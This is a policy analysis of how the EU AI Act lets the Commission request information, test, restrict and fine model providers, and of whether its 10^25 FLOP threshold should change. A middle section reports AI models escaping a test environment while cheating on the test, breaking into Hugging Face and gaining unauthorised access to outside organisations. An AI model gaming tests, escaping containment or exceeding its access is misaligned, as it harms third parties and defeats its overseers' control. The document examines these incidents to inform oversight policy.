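Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under the Act, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation first. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the provider for not answering, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

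An investigation can also start with the scientific panel, whose independent experts took office in June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to.

Before the AI Office can test a model under Article 92, it must consult the AI Board, a committee of the member states. It can then test only if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the stricter class. The second ground is broad because the Office does not have to show that anything is wrong with the model. The Office can demand access to the model through the provider's programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry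 out the tests.

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can tell a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern.

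Oddly, the article does not attach that condition to a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider forced to pull its model on weaker evidence than the Commission needs to require a new filter would have a good argument in court, so the Commission will probably want an evaluation in both cases. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can also settle by making the offer binding and closing the case.

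Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the turnover is €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's reply before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

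### Use before release

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act is less clear because it exempts research and testing before release, though the Commission applies the duties for the stricter class from pre-training onwards.

The case for using these powers before release is strongest for document requests, because the Commission can hardly supervise duties that begin with training if it may not ask about them. The case is weaker for evaluations, although a company that has notified a model and plans to sell it in the EU would struggle to argue that the model is only research. The Commission could in theory restrict a model before release, but withdrawing or recalling one makes sense only after release. It could fine a company for something done before release only if a duty already applied then, such as the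 duty to notify.

The question became practical in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software while trying to cheat on the test. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

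Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent (a model that acts on its own) into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports his view and an unnamed Commission official's reply. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission likens the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

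The comparison is stronger as a policy argument than as a legal one. The exemption depends on whether a provider has put the model on the market, and breaking into another company's computers does not meet that condition. The Commission's reading is also awkward because a company might have no duty to contain a model until containment has failed.

The Commission has a safer argument about models that are on sale or go on sale later, because Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it. Stan describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU in July, the exemption would give OpenAI little protection over how it handled the model. However, Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market.

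### Who pays for delay and doubt

When a decision is slow or uncertain, prior approval places the burden on the developer and its customers, whereas the AI Act places it on the people the model might harm while the Commission makes its case.

In both systems, the invented company Halden has a model that gave dangerous help in 30 of 1,000 test attempts. The licensing authority's limit is 10, and Halden's own limit is 50. The dates in the last column are also invented, except for the model report deadline, because the Act sets no time limit for investigations.

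| Date | Approval before release | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Halden applies and waits | Halden releases the model |
| 22 June | Testing continues | The AI Office receives the full model report |
| 6 July | Halden works on its filters | The Office asks why Halden's limit is 50 |
| 20 July | Halden works on its filters | Halden replies that similar help is available in textbooks |
| 30 July | The authority approves the model after a second test with eight failures | After consulting the AI Board, the Office demands access to the model |
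| 31 August | The model is on sale with the better filters | The Office's testers conclude that the help goes well beyond textbooks |
| 15 September | The model is on sale with the better filters | Halden promises better filters, and the Commission makes the promise binding |

The approval system delays the release by 59 days. Under the Act, the public can use the model with the weak filters for 106 days. If the model's help is no better than a textbook's, the delay deprives Halden of two months of sales and its customers of two months of use, with no benefit. If somebody uses the model in June to work on a dangerous virus, the promise made in September comes too late to prevent it.

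Halden might also refuse to promise anything. Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk, so Halden could argue that 50 was a reasonable limit and that it had followed its own published method. The Commission would have to prove otherwise, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime. If the model needed approval before release, the same disagreement among experts would keep it off the market.

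The threat of a fine shifts some of the cost back to Halden and gives it a reason to test carefully before release. It deters Halden more from hiding bad results than from judging them generously, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, disclosed the requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing on 1 September.

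Some of the requests concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor the use of a model after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

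More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. A guest in the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says the news service MLex later identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as recipients.

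The break-ins led to more specific questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October, and its members then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to explain every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

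These questions are valuable because outsiders knew little about how often such escapes happen, and the panel's experts had warned Virkkunen that many incidents might go unreported. But all the known enforcement steps up to early December 2026 are requests for information. In November, campaign groups were still urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

#### The staff behind the powers

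Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. In late September, the New York Times reported that the Office's AI safety unit had about 40, a figure quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two figures probably describe the same group at slightly different times. The Times also reported that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

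The Office can get help from the scientific panel and hire outside experts for an evaluation. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies that build on a model and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may matter most, because employees know about failed tests and escapes that their company has not reported.

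When the AI Office is short of staff, it checks fewer models, and the companies lose nothing. But a staff shortage at a licensing authority delays releases, unless the law treats silence as approval, so the companies waiting have a reason to ask for the authority to get a bigger budget.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog post". He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. However, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so his complaint may have been about the timing. Either way, the Office depended on OpenAI to find out what had happened.

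### Models that never go on sale

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the break-in that an internal-only research model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses this to ask whether the AI Act applies to models that a company never releases.

The Act covers an internal model only if its work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If a company uses a model to check every message to its public chatbot for abuse, the model is essential to the chatbot, even though customers never see it. A model that drafts the office holiday rota is clearly not essential to a product or service for others. A research model that writes code and designs experiments for the next product is harder to classify. Andrš considers this case especially important because developers already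 rely heavily on AI in their research, and because such systems might one day create new versions of themselves without human help.

The Act's wording and its exemption for research fit better with reading "providing a service" as running the service, not inventing it. On that reading, a research model does not become essential to a service just because the company may be unable to develop its next product without it, which is the argument for applying the Act. A car maker's design software is also essential to the car in one sense, but nobody would say that the car maker has put the software on the market.

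The condition about people's rights might still cover some research models, because a model that breaks into a platform could expose the platform's users' data. But a company has to know at the start of a project whether it must assess a model's risks, and nobody can tell then whether the model will escape two months later.

Andrš warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. That is sensible advice while the law is uncertain, but it is less help to the AI Office, which would have to defend in court the view that the Act covers these models if a company disagreed. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

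Approval before release would not close this gap either, because a company that never releases a model would never have to apply.

### The debate over checks before release

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, because it feared the model could exploit flaws in software. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, Anthropic briefed the Commission on what the model could do, and a parliamentary committee invited the company, Virkkunen and the head of the AI Office to a hearing. The Commission could not yet demand this information because its powers did not begin until August.

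Britain's AI Security Institute published extensive tests of Mythos's hacking abilities within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network without human help. Jimmy Farrell of the campaign group Pour Demain concluded that Europe should combine British technical skill with EU legal powers. In his view, the Act already gave the AI Office a basis for overseeing Mythos if Anthropic planned to release it in the EU.

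The Mythos case does little to support requiring a licence, since the company held the model back without one. It gives more support to having officials who can test models themselves, because a government can't count on every company to show such restraint. Farrell pointed out that OpenAI planned to release a comparable model less restrictively.

The Hugging Face break-in made the subject more urgent. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Jahangir's guest recalled that she also spoke of agents that escape their environments and insert malicious code, and of systems that might one day improve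 themselves.

Slowing development is more ambitious than checking models before release, and harder to put into law. The New York Times reported that by late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to propose stricter rules. They worried about the economic and political consequences if other countries did not follow.

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Her position is easier to defend for models on the market than for models in testing. The two cases that caused the alarm involved models in testing, and her officials need a disputed reading of the Act to cover them.

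#### What the critics asked for

Several members of Parliament, including Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, wanted clearer rules on liability, meaning who pays when a model causes harm. Voss also said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission had withdrawn an earlier proposal for an AI liability law. Such a law would have the company pay for its mistakes, rather than the victims, without making the company wait for permission. But victims would be paid only after the damage was done, and only if they could trace the harm to a model.

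In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter. They asked the Commission to follow up its questions by using the rest of its powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the compute and test results that companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They supported a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

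The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November by the Commission's science and ethics advisers, went a little further. It recommends stronger testing and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while lower-risk applications may progress faster. It also calls for Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

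These proposals come close to prior approval, but none would require a company to wait for official permission before releasing a model. Campaigners and advisers wanted tests, verification and the power to remove a model, and the members of Parliament wanted companies to pay for damage. ControlAI's licensing plan would require permission, but it is not a proposal to amend the AI Act.

#### The objection that the developers are elsewhere

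Members of Parliament had mixed reactions to von der Leyen's speech. Sceptics answered that most leading AI developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

The objection is a strong argument against the idea that Europe could set the pace of development. An EU authority could keep an American model off the European market, but the company could still train it, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. Europeans would lose access to the model and still be exposed to attacks by people who had it. Requiring a European licence for releases would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

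The objection is weaker against checks on what companies sell in the EU. The AI Act already applies to American providers, and most of the large ones signed the Code of Practice rather than leave a rich market. A company might accept a wait of a few weeks for the same reason, but a long or unpredictable wait could lead it to launch elsewhere first.

The Commission is seeking an international agreement to address the wider problem. Virkkunen has pursued one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A separate initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, seeks an international body to monitor AI safety. The American government opposed international regulation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen said there was a chance to discuss the subject with Congress, but that it would take time.

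## How the threshold ages and how it can be changed

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP largely determines how many models the AI Office's small safety unit has to supervise. Since negotiators settled on that number in December 2023, companies have used far more compute for training, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But they have also learned to get more out of each operation, which is a reason to lower it.

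### More spending and better methods

A fixed threshold covers more models as spending grows. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. At that rate, a threshold set at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would have to rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 by December 2026 to keep pace. Raising the threshold tenfold would offset only 17 months of growth. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold.

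Better methods have the opposite effect, because new models can match older ones with less compute. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that efficiency doubles every year. Matching a model that initially needed 10^25 FLOP would take 5 × 10^24 after one year, 2.5 × 10^24 after two and 1.25 × 10^24 after three. A company could then match the original model with an eighth of the compute and have none of the duties for the stricter class, unless the Commission designated its model.

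The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |

In the last row, the compute needed after three years is a tenth of the amount above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

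Researchers disagree about which row is closest to reality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that an influential 2024 study found a gain of 2.83 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times. That estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and follows the model that needed the least compute to reach each level of ability.

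Anson Ho reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to show long-term trends. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, partly because different methods support it. One of his examples is OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge though both took the same amount of training compute.

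Companies training well below the threshold may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute the larger the model is: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In one of its experiments, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as the old one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about models near 10^25.

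Small developers can also gain from distillation. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its parent model's abilities with only 3% of the parent's training compute.

### What the threshold is supposed to follow

A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day has to rise with spending, while one meant to identify every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve.

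The AI Act mostly supports the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But how dangerous a capability is does not depend on how advanced other models are. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2024 can still do so in 2027, when it may look primitive. It becomes less dangerous only if defences improve, for example if DNA suppliers screen orders.

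Erben and colleagues want the threshold to keep pace with the leading models. They suggest it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced ones, and regulators should deal with dangerous abilities in smaller models by other means. Lowering the threshold would be a last resort because it would also cover many old models. To avoid that, lawmakers might have to exempt models developed before a certain date.

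Their approach assumes that training compute grows faster than efficiency, and they warned that it would have problems if efficiency gains overtook spending. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, twice the growth in compute, which implies that this has already happened. His range is too wide to be sure, but his estimate makes a higher threshold riskier than it looked in 2025.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, assumes the second purpose. It argues that a threshold must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. If a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train such a model, rules based on compute would probably stop working altogether.

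### How many models cross 10^25

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the EU's threshold. About 30 publicly available models had exceeded it when the forecast was published in April 2025.

Kumar and Manning began by projecting the world's total compute for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast based on the supply and use of chips was for 3.4-fold growth a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that companies would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and running existing models.

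Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90% of the total, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be enough for six models of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. They repeated the calculation with many values for the uncertain quantities, such as the largest model's share of the total.

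Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). They expect each year to add more models than the year before.

These are running totals of released models, so GPT-4 still counts in 2028 even if hardly anyone uses it. The figures also differ from the number of models the AI Act covers. They include some models that will never be on sale in the EU, and they leave out others because the database covers only notable models.

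Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that may be above it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count is a minimum for late 2026, and it leaves out Grok 4. The count also can't be used to check whether Kumar and Manning's forecast is on track, because their starting figure came from Epoch AI a few weeks or months earlier.

Even the count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI calls its judgement "speculative" for ten of them, and it often has to infer compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

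The 33 models came from only 12 developers. A company that signs the Code of Practice writes one safety framework for all its models and a report on each model, so a growing number of models means more reports to read, but not necessarily many more companies to supervise.

Erben and colleagues' forecasts for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. Ho said in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the past year "without much training compute growth," which is a reason to doubt the highest forecasts.

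A higher threshold would also go out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, still has 61 by 2030.

### Compute that the threshold misses

A company can improve a model's answers by giving it more compute when people use it, which doesn't add to its training compute. For example, the model can write 100 solutions to a programming problem, test them and return the one that works.

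*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model might need 10^26 FLOP of training to do a task if it answers straight away, but only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many times. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, two models could do the same work while only one of them is above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues reply that compute used after release is outside the scope of a rule for developers, since the companies using the model decide how much to use. That division of responsibility is fair when the user is a bank with its own computers, but less convincing when the developer also runs the chatbot and chooses how long the model reasons. The Code of Practice partly addresses this, because signatories should consider the compute available during use when they assess a model's risks, but it applies only to models already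 in the stricter class.

Developers can also fine-tune, enlarge or reuse parts of an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. According to a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, and it was likely to use more again for GPT-6.

Erben and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds would become useless for prevention if companies kept their base models and improved them with little compute, though they saw no sign of this yet. GPT-5 was a step in that direction. One such case does not show that compute no longer predicts ability, especially if developers return to larger training runs whenever they have enough chips.

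The one-third rule for companies that modify other developers' models has had little practical effect on the class of models with systemic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Office knew of no modification in use large enough to make a company the provider of such a model.

### How the Commission can change the number

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. Article 51(3), as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the Commission to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Algorithmic improvements could justify a lower number, while better hardware makes large training runs cheaper and could justify a higher one.

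Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Sweden won a comparable case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. That law contained a deadline, while the AI Act lets the Commission judge when an update is necessary, so a similar lawsuit would be harder to win.

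Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which can reject it but not amend it. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, which requires governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together fall short of that, so they could not stop a delegated act on their own. They also could not force the Commission to propose one. Companies have no veto, though they can lobby everyone involved.

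If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 February 2027, it could normally apply from early May, or from early August if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would more than double in size between February and August. Although the procedure is fast for EU law, it is slow relative to AI development, so the Commission would have to set the threshold for the market it expects when the change takes effect rather than the current one.

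The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also withdraw it at any time.

### Pressure to raise or replace it

In a July 2025 statement published with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting said they had written the rules for only about 5 to 15 providers. They feared that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or use other tools, such as a quick way for companies to contest the presumption, measures of capability, or a public statement that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier.

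The drafters' figure is for providers, and the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are still within it. The drafters were right that a rule for the most advanced models should not cover every capable one, but in mid-2025 covering too many models was still a problem for the near future.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is France's Mistral, with models at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would take both models out of the stricter class, making Mistral the main European beneficiary in the short term.

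Bertuzzi also reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported a revision together with a mechanism for contesting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025.

#### The studies for the Joint Research Centre

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to identify and classify these models, which do not represent the Commission's position. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP right away so that officials can concentrate on a manageable number of models. They also recommend a review twice a year and a permanent team of experts to monitor developments between reviews. Because training takes two to six months, they want the Commission to publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall, so that the rules do not change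 unexpectedly while a company is training a model.

On Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, though several models have no estimate. The higher threshold would certainly exclude old models such as GPT-4, and could also exclude new models whose abilities come from better methods. The Commission could designate the new models one by one, but the small team whose workload the higher threshold was supposed to reduce would then have to find them.

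Another of the studies proposes measuring a model's reach, the number of people who use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that this could identify models whose widespread use may affect society. Reach is a better measure of risks such as manipulation of public opinion than of risks such as hacking or weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause harm.

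#### What the Commission has done

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

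The EU changed the AI Act in summer 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its simplification plans, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), does not list it among the main proposed changes. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months and added two bans, but rolled back nothing that already applied. The rules for general-purpose models already applied, so they were not rolled back.

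The reform did not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari's overview of September 2026 lists it as in force, and a delegated act adopted after that could hardly have taken effect by early December, because the period for objections lasts three months.

### Other ways to draw the line

#### A threshold that moves by itself

A law could define the stricter class by comparison with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly the amount of training compute that the invented company Halden plans to use for its model.

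This would keep the workload steady without any new decisions, but Halden could not plan around it. If a rival announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP while Halden's model was in training, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and Halden's model would leave the class even though it was no safer. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might time such announcements to influence the threshold. A moving threshold would also miss efficient models, and it would miss more of them as it rose.

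#### The American thresholds

The American rules mostly use 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to many countries. The framework required prior approval based on a compute threshold, but only for sending weights abroad, not for releasing a chatbot in the US. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

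California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though each developer would have judged that risk itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

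A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its duties are much lighter, so an inaccurate threshold does less damage. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. State officials will recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make any changes.

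New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally resembled SB 1047 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Status | Approval needed? |
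|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider successfully contests the presumption; other models by designation | In force | No |
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | No, only reports |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Weights of closed models above 10^26 | Abandoned in May 2025 | Yes, for many exports |
| SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 that cost more than $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 | No |
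| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB 53 | Due to apply from January 2027 | No |
| Relative threshold | Models within a factor of ten of the largest | Proposal | No |

#### Tests on the company

The revenue threshold in SB 53 applies to the company instead of the model. Revenue is easier to check than training compute, and a company cannot avoid the threshold by making its next model more efficient. Officials also do not have to decide when an update becomes a new model.

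But revenue is a poor measure of what a company is building. If Halden trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $50 million a year, California would require it to publish a report on the model but not a risk framework. The same would be true of a new developer with billions from investors and no customers. A threshold based on research spending would cover that developer, but it would need a rule for separating a large company's AI research from its other work.

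California avoids some of these problems by applying its strictest duties only to large companies with large models. A small company with a very powerful model is therefore exempt from them, though it may have fewer people working on safety than its larger rivals.
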